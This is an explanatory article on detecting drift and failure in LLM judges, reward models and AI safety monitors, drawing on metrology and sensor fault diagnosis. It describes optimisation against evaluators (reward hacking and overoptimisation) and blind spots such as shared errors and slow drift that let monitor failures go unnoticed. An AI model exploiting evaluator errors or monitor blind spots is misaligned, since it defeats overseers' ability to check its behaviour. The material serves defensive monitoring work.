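# Detecting drift and failure in AI evaluators, reward models and safety monitors

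## What do AI evaluators, reward models and monitors do, and how can they fail?

An AI evaluator is a model that scores or classifies the output or behaviour of an AI system. Developers rely on evaluators because their systems produce far more text and take far more actions than people could check. The scores help determine which version of a chatbot a company releases, what a language model learns during training, and whether an automated agent may carry out its next step. But an evaluator is itself a model, so it can be wrong, go out of date or change without notice. Methods for finding these failures come partly from machine learning and partly from older fields, mainly metrology (the science of measurement) and fault diagnosis (the branch of engineering that deals with broken sensors and machines).

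### Three kinds of evaluator

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that developers prompt or train to grade the outputs of other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes two common forms. One compares several answers and picks the best, which yields a win rate. The other grades each answer alone against a rubric or an answer key, which yields an accuracy or an average score. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use a judge to grade each turn of German and English online-shopping conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation.

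Developers train a reward model on preference data, usually pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. They then train another model, or select among its outputs, to maximise the reward model's score. If R⁺ is the score of the preferred answer and R⁻ the score of the rejected one, training the reward model minimises −log σ(R⁺ − R⁻), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the result, and a single score means little by itself. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, list three uses: choosing among candidate answers, filtering the data on which a model trains, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning. In the first use, a maths assistant might write sixteen solutions to a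 problem and show the user only the one with the highest score.

A monitor watches a deployed AI system and flags unsafe behaviour. It can be a classifier, a probe (a small classifier that reads another model's internal activations) or a language model. A company might use a monitor to check each of its coding agent's commands before it runs, and require human review for any that would delete data or send out a password. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for product quality: a cheap judge scores every interaction, a stronger and more expensive judge scores a sample, and an on-call team gets an alert when the scores drift down.

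Failures in all three can go unnoticed because the broken tool is the one meant to detect problems. A monitor that has stopped flagging anything leaves the same clean log as a working monitor on a well-behaved system. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the extreme case of a judge that marks every answer correct, which yields a reported accuracy of 100% whatever the true accuracy. Common practice makes such failures easier to miss. Li points out that teams assume the judge doesn't change, so they read a falling score as a decline in the product. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either take the judge's output as ground truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections, such as combining the results of several prompts.

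### A reading as true quality plus error

A simple equation makes the possible failures easier to separate. Take one case, such as a question with an answer or a command with its context. Let q be its true quality by the intended standard, and r the reading that an evaluator gives. Then

r = q + e

where e is the error. For a monitor that only raises a flag or stays silent, q is 1 for unsafe behaviour and 0 for safe behaviour, so e is +1 for a needless flag, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. To compare several evaluators in this way, their scores must first be on a common scale. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put them there by subtracting an offset from each judge's scores and dividing by a scale factor, which they estimate on separate calibration data.

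The equation matches the official vocabulary of measurement, in which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *measurement error* as the measured value minus a reference value. A note to the definition adds that the error is known when the reference is a standard with negligible uncertainty, but unknown when the reference is a true value that nobody has access to. Evaluators mostly work in the second situation, since a developer who already had q for every case would not need them.

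Errors differ in how they behave, and five patterns recur.

- Constant bias is an error of the same size on every case. A judge gives every essay half a point too much.
- Random noise changes unpredictably when the same evaluator reads the same case again. A judge gives an answer 7 on one run and 8 on the next.
- Input-dependent error varies with features of the case, often nonlinearly, so that no fixed offset or rescaling removes it. A judge adds a point for length once an answer passes 500 words.
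- Shared error, or common-mode error, is one that several evaluators make together and in the same direction. Three judges all accept the same invented citation as real.
- Time-varying error changes between one date and another. A judge that was strict in March is lenient in April, after its provider has updated it.

One evaluator can show all of these at once, and each calls for a different remedy. Repeating a measurement helps only with noise. In metrology, random error varies unpredictably over repeated measurements, while systematic error stays constant or varies predictably. A hundred runs of the same judge on the same answer therefore give a precise estimate of the sum of the true quality and the systematic error, but don't show how large each part is. Factories have a similar problem with their gauges, so they separate the variation among parts from the variation added by measurement.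 *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) adapts that method to panels of LLM judges, treating items, judges and small perturbations as separate sources of variation.

Constant bias does little harm to comparisons because it cancels when the same judge scores both sides. Afrin and Shihab point out that an offset shared by every answer to a prompt cannot change which answer is selected, but an error that varies between answers can. Errors that depend on the input are more troublesome, and even very simple judges make them. Suppose a judge fails 10% of correct answers and passes 30% of wrong ones, the error rates used as an illustration in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. A system with a true accuracy of 50% then scores 60% on average (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3), and a system with a true accuracy of 90% scores 84%. The true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24 because the judge overrates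 the weaker system and underrates the stronger one. Anyone who knows both error rates can correct this distortion, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the assumptions behind such a correction may not hold equally well for the different models being compared.

When several evaluators assess the same case, the error of evaluator i is eᵢ = c + uᵢ, where c is the error they all share and uᵢ is specific to that evaluator. If the uᵢ are independent, averaging over many evaluators shrinks their contribution to the error but leaves c unchanged.

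### Four causes of failure

The most obvious cause is a change in the evaluator itself. A judge is often a model hosted by another company, which may replace it with a new version without notice. The team that runs the judge may also edit its instructions, and these edits can affect scores they weren't meant to change. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) began with the observation that adding one example of a four-point answer to the prompt of a judge for a financial advice assistant changed the scores of unrelated answers.

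An evaluator can also fail without changing, because the cases change. When customers ask about new products or attackers find new phrasings, the evaluator receives more inputs of a kind that used to be rare and on which its error e was always large. The function that produces e stays the same. This can happen to reward models too. Liu and colleagues note that many of them, especially those that output only a score, do not generalise reliably to unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels or formats.

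Sometimes the intended standard changes. A shop might decide to let its chatbot mention a customer's past purchases, which its policy used to forbid. The judge still gives conversations that do this the same low scores, which are now wrong because the shop has redefined q. Finding the fault requires comparing the judge's instructions with the new policy, since inspecting the judge or the conversations alone would not reveal it.

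The remaining cause is optimisation against the evaluator. A training process or a search that maximises r can succeed by raising q or by finding cases in which e is high, and the score alone doesn't show which has happened. Afrin and Shihab stress that this happens even when the evaluator stays fixed. If the optimisation goes far enough, it becomes overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The effect resembles a change in the cases, except that the new cases are selected for their high scores rather than drawn at random, so they tend to be ones with large errors that raise the score.

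Authors disagree about which of these to call drift. In metrology, JCGM's term *instrumental drift* covers changes in the measuring instrument but not in the quantity it measures. Li similarly uses "judge drift" for a change in the judge's own behaviour. Kleinkop and colleagues use it for a fixed judge that agrees less with the intended human policy as the stream of cases changes. Judge drift can be defined more broadly to cover both, as a change over time in how well a judge's scores match the intended standard, because either the judge or the cases it sees have changed. System drift is a real change over time in the quality of the system under evaluation. Judge drift and system drift can happen together, since a new version of a chatbot writes different answers and so changes the cases that its judge must grade.

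### Detecting, locating and repairing a fault

The International Federation of Automatic Control's standard list of fault-diagnosis terms, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, distinguishes faults from errors. A fault is an unpermitted deviation in some property of the system, and an error is a deviation of an output from its true or specified value. In an AI evaluator, a badly edited scoring prompt is a fault, and the wrong scores that follow are errors. A fault can exist before it causes any errors. If the edit affects only a rare type of question, the scores look normal until someone asks one.

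*Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (Varga, 2017) treats detection as a yes-or-no decision on whether any fault is present. A detector computes a residual, the difference between a reading and the value expected from the other readings or a model. The residual stays near zero when there is no detectable fault, and the detector raises an alarm when the size of the residual passes a threshold.

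Engineers use the term isolation for finding which component is at fault. Varga describes this as significantly harder than detecting a fault, since it takes a separate decision about every component and should ideally work even when several fail at once. If a chatbot's average score falls by a tenth overnight, the drop is easy to detect, but the cause could be the chatbot, the judge or a different mix of customers. Li observes that a team may roll back a healthy version if it wrongly blames the product, or ship a real regression if it wrongly blames the judge.

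The right repair depends on where the fault is. A team can return to an earlier version of the judge, rewrite its instructions, retrain a reward model or subtract a bias from the scores. Estimating the bias requires a reference value, because instrumental bias is defined in metrology as the average of repeated readings minus a reference value. Kleinkop and colleagues note that revising the instructions to correct known failures can make the judge do worse on cases it used to handle well. A repaired evaluator therefore needs to be checked again.

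### False alarms, missed detections and delay

Any check on an evaluator can fail in two ways. It can raise an alarm when nothing has changed (a false alarm), or raise none when there is a real fault (a missed detection). When the evaluator is a monitor, these errors are easy to confuse with the monitor's own. A monitor that flags a harmless command is wrong about the agent, while a check that flags a sound monitor as broken is wrong about the monitor.

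*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) defines the false-alarm rate of a continuously running check as one divided by the average number of observations before an alarm when no change ever occurs. A check that gives a false alarm once every thousand observations on average has a rate of 0.001. Li sets a stricter kind of limit by bounding the probability of ever giving a false alarm.

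Detection delay is the number of observations between the start of a fault and the alarm. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) similarly defines isolation delay as the number of observations until the faulty component is known. In its scheme, isolation can begin only after detection. How long a delay lasts depends on how often readings arrive. Sixty observations take two months at one a day, but one second at sixty a second. A late alarm can be as bad as none if the company has already released the model.

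Making a detector quicker to catch a change also makes it more prone to false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a stream of random readings whose average rises at observation 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to see on a plot. Their detector adds up the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the running total passes a threshold. With the threshold at 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would catch the change much sooner, but it would also raise a false alarm at observation 112.

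No detector can fully avoid this trade-off between false alarms and delay. When false alarms must be very rare, the average delay for a change at the least favourable moment cannot fall much below |log α| / D. Here α is the permitted false-alarm rate, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the readings after the change differ statistically from those before it. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only a fixed number of observations to this limit. The size of the fault matters more. For normally distributed readings whose average shifts, D grows with the square of the shift, so a fault half as large takes about four times as long to find. Slow or slight changes in a judge therefore take longest to detect.

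### Can imperfect readings check one another?

The surest way to find a failing evaluator is to compare it with trusted answers, but those usually come from people, and people are the expense that evaluators exist to save. So the central question is when several imperfect readings can expose a failing evaluator without a trusted answer. Engineers do something of this kind with redundant sensors. If two evaluators read the same case, then

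r₁ − r₂ = (q + c + u₁) − (q + c + u₂) = u₁ − u₂

and the unknown true quality q drops out. Engineers call such a combination a parity check. If one judge has begun to add a point to every long answer and the other has not, the difference will show it, though not which of the two is at fault. The shared error c drops out along with q, however, so a difference near zero is what two accurate judges would produce, and also what two judges would produce if both had begun to add the same point.

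## What makes an LLM judge's scores change over time?

Teams usually validate an LLM judge by having people label some cases and measuring how often the judge agrees with them. The result holds for one model, one prompt and one mix of cases. Researchers have measured the effect of changing each of these, mostly while keeping everything else the same.

### Replacing the model

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, gave the same cases to eight judges. Four were Qwen3 models, an open-weight family from Alibaba, with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The others were successive releases, M2 to M2.7, from the Chinese company MiniMax. In three of the four datasets, the judge picks the better of two answers: LLMBar (419 pairs designed to mislead judges), PandaLM (894 pairs on broad topics) and a sample of 1,997 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where members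 of the public compare chatbots. In the fourth, the judge grades 200 answers to technical questions on a three-level scale.

Newer and larger judges were often no better. Only the increase from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a reliable gain, raising accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, with a smaller gain on the Arena sample. Consecutive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points in pairwise accuracy, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant, though the datasets may have been too small to detect a gain of one or two points. Results on one dataset also didn't reliably predict results on the others. The largest Qwen3 judge was 21 points more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar but one point less accurate on PandaLM.

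A judge's verdicts can change even when its accuracy doesn't. Two judges that are each right about 85% of pairs can disagree on 30% of them if they are wrong about different pairs. Yang and colleagues report accuracy rather than the movement of individual scores. Zhang and Yang (2026) measured that movement directly in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They had an older and a newer version of each of three open-weight judges score 348 research proposals, derived from machine-learning conference submissions, using the same prompt. They fixed their main hypotheses and analyses in advance. The table gives their results, with the first two measures in standard deviations of the scores.

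| Replacement | Average shift | Gap between sound and flawed proposals | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% |

The last column overstates the effect of the new versions, because running the same version twice also changes which proposals reach the top 30%. Switching to the new version added 12 percentage points to that variation for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

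Zhang and Yang describe the score that judge version v gives to proposal x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

where z(x) contains separate assessments of criteria such as soundness and novelty, w_v is the weight on each criterion, b_v is an offset, and the increasing function g_v turns the sum into a score. A new version can change any of these. A different offset makes the judge stricter or more lenient but leaves the proposals in the same order. Different weights reverse the order of some pairs. If g_v becomes nearly flat, very different proposals get the same score. The equation is an idealisation, since nobody can observe z(x), but each kind of change leaves its own pattern in the scores.

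The Qwen update mostly shifted scores by a constant amount. The Gemma update changed how the proposals ranked. Its average score moved only slightly, but the new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote a specific commentary on each one, so someone reading a few of its reviews might not have noticed a problem. The same version could still distinguish good work from bad on a set of code reviews.

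A newer version of a judge can be stricter or more lenient than the one before it. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus as reviewers of 24 papers. The prompt stated an acceptance rate of about 30%, but Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Nineteen papers went from acceptance to rejection, and none went the other way. In contrast, the Qwen and Mistral updates made those judges more lenient.

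Agreement with people is just as hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay scoring, starting from the hypothesis that updates would alter strictness but leave agreement with human scores about the same. Strictness changed in all five, but agreement also changed measurably in four. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, it rose by roughly 0.04 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell by roughly 0.11 from 4.5 to 4.6. A team that validated the first update and accepted the second without checking it would have ended up with a judge that agreed with human scores less than the original did.

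### Changes behind an unchanged model name

An LLM judge's scores can change if the provider silently replaces the model behind an endpoint. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring search and recommendation results with an LLM judge, treats this as a long-term risk. Some providers offer dated snapshots for customers who want a stable model, but even these may not behave consistently.

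*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, with the August 2024 snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o as the evaluator. The effect under study averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. After checking the procedure and the endpoint, the researchers concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. This is a single case, and outsiders cannot inspect the hosted model to confirm the update.

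*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which studied moral judgement rather than grading, found a similar change between June and August in a model with a pinned checkpoint. One component of the bias halved, while a related component stayed exactly the same. Besides the weights, the provider controls the software that runs the model and, in this case, how often the model reasons before answering. A matching version number in a log therefore doesn't guarantee that two scores came from the same system, and the study recommends recording the date and some reference behaviour as well as the version number.

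### Editing the prompt

In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a workshop study, Zhu tested what happens when only the judge's instructions change. ChatGPT graded the same eight outputs from Google's Gemini under three versions of a judge prompt. The average score out of 10 was 0 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. The judge found that all eight outputs lacked a required three-section structure when it used the first version, but that none did when it used the other two. Unless the edits redefined the requirement, at least one version of the judge was wrong about every output.

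Zhu also edited the prompt of the models that wrote the outputs, making the required structure implicit instead of explicit, and left the judge's prompt unchanged. The number of outputs without the structure rose from 8 to 34 out of 48, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75. Someone who saw only the average on a dashboard could not tell which of the two prompts had changed.

Eight outputs and one judge are too few to show how much prompt edits usually matter, and other experiments found smaller effects. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, removing one sentence about calibration raised the acceptance rate of each of four models by 8 to 21 percentage points. Replacing the model had a larger effect, with a gap of 43 to 79 points between old and new versions under every prompt or client software change tested.

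The same edit can also affect judges differently. *MOSS* reports that changes in the prompt or response format moved the AUC of OpenAI's o3 by about 0.04, but made GPT-5 and Gemini materially worse. AUC is the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The effect of changing the model can also depend on the prompt. When Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the new Mistral judge regained part of the spread in scores it had lost, while its predecessor behaved as before. A prompt that works with one version may therefore need to be validated again with the next, even if nobody has edited it.

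### Grading answers from newer models

An unchanged judge can become less accurate when the answers it grades change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* by dividing answer-writing models into two groups. The weaker, mostly older models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. They then trained judges on pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, from one group or the other, using all nine combinations of three base models and three training methods.

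All nine judges trained on weaker models' answers were less accurate on stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. In the reverse test, judges trained on stronger models' answers did worse on weaker models' answers in eight of nine combinations. A mismatch between the training answers and the new ones fits both results better than the idea that a strong model's wrong answers are more convincing and fool any judge more often. That idea could explain part of the first result, but it implies that weaker models' answers should have been easier to judge.

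Training new judges on stronger models' answers improved accuracy on such answers in every combination, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The new judges could also replace the old ones with little loss of accuracy on weaker models' answers, where the change ranged from a 3.3-point drop to a 2.1-point gain. Updating an existing judge with the newer answers, instead of training a new one from scratch, also reduced the drop in accuracy between weaker and stronger models' answers. For the judge based on Llama-3.1-8B, that drop shrank from 5.5 to 2.9 points.

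New questions reduced judges' accuracy more than new models did. Singh and colleagues tested judges on fresh answers to both questions from their training set and unfamiliar questions. Accuracy was lower on the unfamiliar questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. A team that tests a judge only on questions from its training set will therefore tend to overestimate its accuracy in use.

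All of these judges were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters, and were trained specifically to grade. The figures come from maths problems whose answers a program can check. The researchers found broadly similar patterns on multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, but the losses may differ in size for a large general-purpose model that grades essays or customer service.

### Recalibrating a judge as the cases change

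A team can keep adjusting a judge as the cases it scores change. Kleinkop and colleagues built PromptOps to do this. It compares the judge's scores with human feedback and periodically runs an optimisation program that revises the judge's prompt, for instance by rewriting the scoring rubric or choosing new examples. They tested it on sequences of 500 turns from online-shopping conversations, in which the distribution of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. They measured the average distance between the judge's score and the human score on a five-point scale.

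When the cases changed, a judge that kept its original prompt sometimes agreed more closely with the human scores. Kleinkop and colleagues report each revised judge's error and its improvement over the original prompt, so the original prompt's error can be estimated. With a small GPT-5.4 model as judge, that error rose in one type of sequence from about 0.5 before the break to 0.75 after it. In another type, which began with low-scoring conversations, it fell from about 0.83 to 0.62. The original prompt was evidently worse at grading those early conversations, so the change in cases made the unmodified judge look better.

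In that second type of sequence, performance dropped most for the judges that had been adapting. Before the break, one method, which rewrites only the rubric, had cut error to 0.37, 58% lower than with the original prompt. Immediately afterwards its error was 0.66, 12% higher than with the original prompt at that point. Kleinkop and colleagues think the rubric may have become too specialised to the earlier conversations, although their experiment cannot confirm this.

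Recalibration restored much of the lost performance, but usually not all of it. By the end, all twelve combinations of six methods and two judge models were again better than the original prompt, but ten had not regained their earlier lead over it. Recovery could also be slow. In a third type of sequence, the rubric method's error was 0.36 before the break and 1.10 just after it. The error rose to 1.33 after the next scheduled revision, at turn 265, and fell to 0.44 only after the last one, at turn 417. The revision at turn 265 may have failed to help because the program chose among candidate rubrics by testing them on turns 96 to 163, all of which came before the break.

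In the sequences that began with low scores, the overall error fell from 0.53 to 0.47 when the program reacted faster, revising the rubric whenever the average error over the last 20 turns reached 0.4 instead of on the fixed schedule. But this meant more revisions, and each one requires many calls to a language model. In a preliminary comparison without a break, one of the best methods for the judge based on Google's Gemma 4 used about 18.7 million tokens to reach an average error of 0.5. A larger version of the same method used 26.3 million and did no better.

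The experiment leaves out the cost of human ratings, which may be the greatest expense. PromptOps received the average of three human ratings for every turn, immediately after the judge had scored it. Few companies have such feedback, and a company that had it would have little need for the judge. With sparse, late or contradictory ratings, PromptOps would take longer to detect a problem and have less to learn from. Kleinkop and colleagues accept that their results do not yet show the method is ready for real use.

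### Why a better judge also breaks comparison with old scores

A judge's scores can shift because the judge has improved, so a shift alone does not show that it has become worse. The judge in the earlier example made errors that turned true accuracies of 50% and 90% into scores of 60% and 84%. If its replacement fails only 5% of correct answers and passes only 5% of wrong ones, the weaker system now scores 50% (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) and the stronger one 86%. The weaker system appears to have declined by ten points and the stronger one to have improved by two, although neither has changed.

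The updates that Zhang and Yang studied show the same effect. The new Qwen and Gemma judges separated sound proposals from flawed ones much more clearly than their predecessors did, but in each case more than a third of the top 30% of proposals changed. A funding programme that used such a judge to shortlist proposals could not compare scores from before and after the update, even though the new judge was probably better.

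Converting old scores to the new scale works only if the judge's offset is all that has changed. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line from old scores to new ones. For Qwen, a line fitted to at least 40 proposals usually accounted for about three quarters of the average shift. But for both Qwen and Gemma, even a line fitted to 220 proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed. Any formula that uses only the old score will give two proposals with the same old score the same converted score, even if their actual new scores differ.

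Zhu advises keeping the judge's version fixed and never pooling scores from different versions. Scoring an anchor set periodically can reveal an unannounced version change. After such a change, a team that wants to compare a product's current release with last year's has to grade both with the same judge, so it needs to have kept last year's outputs, not just their scores.

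## How does redundancy reveal a faulty sensor?

Aircraft, power stations and particle accelerators depend on sensors that engineers cannot check against a trusted standard while the machine is running, so they compare the sensors with one another. Sometimes the sensors measure the same quantity, and sometimes they measure different quantities related by a physical law.

### Several sensors for one quantity

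*Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (Chow, 1980) defines direct redundancy as a relationship among simultaneous sensor readings. Two thermometers in one room have it because their readings should be equal. Four accelerometers mounted at different angles also have it. They measure motion in only three dimensions, so three of the readings determine what the fourth should be.

If two sensors measuring the same quantity disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three, engineers can take a majority vote and treat the odd one out as faulty. They need five sensors in total to outvote two faulty ones. Chow notes that this approach needs a lot of duplicate hardware and cannot detect a fault in an actuator, such as an engine or a valve motor.

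### The parity check in general form

The parity check for two evaluators extends to any number of sensors. Suppose that m sensors respond to k unknown quantities. Then

y = Cx + e

where y lists the readings, x the unknown quantities and e the errors. The matrix C describes how each reading depends on each unknown. Engineers look for another matrix V such that VC = 0. Multiplying the readings by V gives

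Vy = VCx + Ve = Ve

The unknown quantities cancel, leaving a residual that depends only on the errors. If the unknowns affect the readings in k independent ways, V can have m − k independent rows, and each row is a separate check. With as many independent unknowns as readings, there are no checks.

A parity check cannot detect errors that equal Cd for some d, because then Ve = VCd = 0 and the readings are exactly what healthy sensors would give if the true values were x + d. *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* (Chow, Lou and colleagues, 1984) describes this geometrically. Healthy readings can lie only in certain directions, and a parity check measures how far the actual readings deviate at right angles to them.

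When n sensors measure one quantity, C is a column of n ones. One suitable V subtracts the mean reading from each sensor's reading, so the residual for sensor i is

rᵢ = yᵢ − ȳ = eᵢ − ē

where ȳ is the mean reading and ē the mean error. These residuals always add up to zero, so n sensors provide only n − 1 independent checks.

### Three thermometers

Suppose three thermometers are in a room whose true temperature is 20 °C. Each is normally accurate to about a tenth of a degree, and a residual larger than half a degree raises an alarm.

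| What has gone wrong | Readings (°C) | Mean | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third reads 4 degrees high | 20.1, 19.9, 24.0 | 21.3 | −1.2, −1.4, +2.7 |
| The first two read 4 degrees high | 24.1, 23.9, 20.0 | 22.7 | +1.4, +1.2, −2.7 |
| All three read 4 degrees high | 24.1, 23.9, 24.0 | 24.0 | +0.1, −0.1, 0.0 |

The check works when one thermometer is faulty. All three residuals exceed the threshold because the faulty reading raises the mean, but the third is by far the largest. Subtracting the median instead of the mean makes the result even clearer, giving residuals of 0.0, −0.2 and +3.9.

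When the first two thermometers fail together, the largest residual again belongs to the third, which is now the only healthy one. A better formula would not help, because the same three readings would appear in a room at 24 °C if the third thermometer read 4 degrees low. An engineer who blames the third thermometer is assuming that one fault is more likely than two.

When all three thermometers read 4 degrees high, the residuals are as small as they would be with no fault, so there is no alarm. Adding ten more thermometers with the same error would not reveal the fault. Detecting it requires an independent reference, such as a bath of melting ice, which is at 0 °C.

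Engineers can also locate a single fault with fewer residuals than sensors. In this room, y₁ − y₂ and y₂ − y₃ are enough. A fault in the first thermometer changes only y₁ − y₂, a fault in the third changes only y₂ − y₃, and a fault in the second changes both by equal and opposite amounts. Chow calls each pattern a failure direction. But simultaneous faults can produce the same pattern as a single fault. Equal errors in the first two thermometers cancel in y₁ − y₂ and change only y₂ − y₃, as a fault in the third would.

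### Sensors linked by a model

Engineers can avoid some duplicate hardware by using a model that links different quantities, an approach called analytical redundancy. Chow uses the term broadly, counting direct redundancy as its simplest form. Chow and Willsky (1984) argue in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* that carefully designed residuals can make fault detection robust to errors in the model.

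An aircraft's speed sensor and accelerometer measure different things, but each constrains the other. If v(k) is the speed at reading k, a(k) the acceleration and T the time between readings, then

v(k+1) = v(k) + T·a(k)

and the residual is v(k+1) − v(k) − T·a(k). An aircraft that flies at 100 metres per second and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared should reach 101 metres per second half a second later. If the speed sensor then gives 104, the residual is 3, and one of the two instruments must be wrong. Replacing the acceleration reading with the engine's commanded force, and allowing for drag, gives a similar check on the engine, which direct redundancy could not provide.

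The way engineers calculate the residual affects how long a fault stays visible. Suppose the speed sensor starts reading 3 metres per second too high and stays that way. The residual is 3 when the fault begins and zero from the next reading on, because v(k+1) and v(k) then contain the same error, which cancels. A detector that misses the first jump can't find the fault in later residuals.

Chow describes two ways around this. Engineers can take one early speed reading and predict every later speed from the accelerometer alone. The residual then stays at 3, but small accelerometer errors accumulate, so they have to restart the prediction from time to time. Alternatively, after each reading, they can move the prediction towards the speed sensor's reading by a fraction h of the current residual. This keeps the accumulated noise bounded, but the prediction gradually follows the faulty sensor.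 With h = 0.1, the residual of 3 shrinks to about 1 after ten readings.

Voting also works with relations of this kind. Chow's generalised version requires every component to appear in at least one relation and to be absent from at least one other. A faulty component violates every relation that includes it, while a relation that still holds is evidence that all its components are healthy. Voting can identify the wrong component when a fault takes longer to show in some relations than in others. In one of Chow's examples, a faulty sensor violates one relation at once and another only a step later, so a decision made after the first step wrongly identifies an actuator as faulty.

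### What the method assumes

Parity checks work as described only under four conditions.

- Engineers know how the readings depend on the true values. If they use a slightly wrong C, the true values no longer cancel. Suppose one of three thermometers has a scale that runs 2% high and nobody has allowed for it. Its residual is about 0.3 at 20 °C but 0.7 at 50 °C, so an alarm set at half a degree will go off on hot days.
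- There are more independent readings than unknowns. Otherwise some choice of true values explains any set of readings, and no residual is left.
- Few components fail at once. Majority voting needs a healthy majority, and Chow's voting logic assumes a single failure for simplicity.
- Engineers know how noisy the healthy readings are. If the thermometers' random errors had a standard deviation of half a degree instead of a tenth, each residual would pass the half-degree threshold more than a fifth of the time with nothing wrong.

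An accurate model is often the hardest requirement to meet. Chow compares two ways of relating an aircraft's speed to its acceleration. The aerodynamic relation depends on forces that engineers know only from tests, and it can be quite inaccurate. The kinematic relation uses only the definition of acceleration as the rate of change of speed, so it holds for any aircraft. A residual based on kinematics is therefore much less likely to indicate a fault when the real error is in the model.

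Chow, Lou and colleagues turned this preference into a calculation. No single V will cancel the true values in every model across a plausible range, so they use a standard matrix method, the singular value decomposition, to find the checks that come closest. They rank these checks by how much of the true values remains. They credit the idea of weighing each relation's reliability to earlier work on the F-8, an experimental NASA aircraft, and considered that work by far the most successful flight test of such methods up to then. *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis* (Deckert, 1983) covers the aircraft's flight control sensors.

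### Nonlinear systems

Many systems don't obey a linear equation, but a parity check is still possible if engineers can calculate the same unmeasured quantity in two ways. *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (Eichler, Branlard and Timm, 2022) does this for an X-ray laser that accelerates electrons with radio waves in several hundred superconducting cavities. In a quench, part of a cavity's wall stops superconducting and the accelerating field collapses. The laser's existing safety system switches off the radio power when a measure of how well a cavity stores energy drops, because a drop can indicate a quench. It did so 34 times during 15 weeks in 2020, but only 18 of these were real quenches.

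The residual comes from a physical model of the cavity. The field inside has two measured components, P₁ and P₂, and so does the incoming radio wave, F₁ and F₂. Leaving out the effect of the electron beam, the model is

dP₁/dt = −ωP₁ − δP₂ + 2ωF₁

dP₂/dt = −ωP₂ + δP₁ + 2ωF₂

where ω is a known property of the cavity (its half bandwidth) and δ is the detuning, the gap between the driving frequency and the cavity's own resonance. No instrument measures δ, but each equation gives an estimate of it:

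δ₁ = (−dP₁/dt − ωP₁ + 2ωF₁) / P₂

δ₂ = (dP₂/dt + ωP₂ − 2ωF₂) / P₁

The residual is δ₁ − δ₂. It is nonlinear because it divides measured signals by one another, but the unknown still cancels, as it does with the thermometers. Finding a combination that cancels the unknown is routine for linear models but can be very difficult for nonlinear ones.

To decide whether a residual is too large, Eichler and colleagues use a generalised likelihood ratio test. It compares two explanations of the last K residuals: that they vary around zero, or that they vary around some other value, which the test sets to whatever fits best. If the noise is normally distributed with variance σ², the logarithm of the ratio is

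λ = K·r̄² / (2σ²)

where r̄ is the average of the K residuals. A small but persistent shift can therefore count as much as a large, brief one. They raised an alarm when λ passed 10.8, which requires an average about 4.6 standard errors from zero. With normal noise, that would give a false alarm rate of about 0.0003%. The actual noise wasn't normal, because rounding in the digital signals distorted it, so they chose the threshold by checking that it caused no alarms on data from healthy operation.

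They also had to correct for the electron beam, which their recordings didn't include. Its effect repeated from pulse to pulse, so they averaged the residual over many pulses and subtracted that average. The correction works for any steady mismatch between the model and the machine, but it would also hide a fault present throughout the averaging period.

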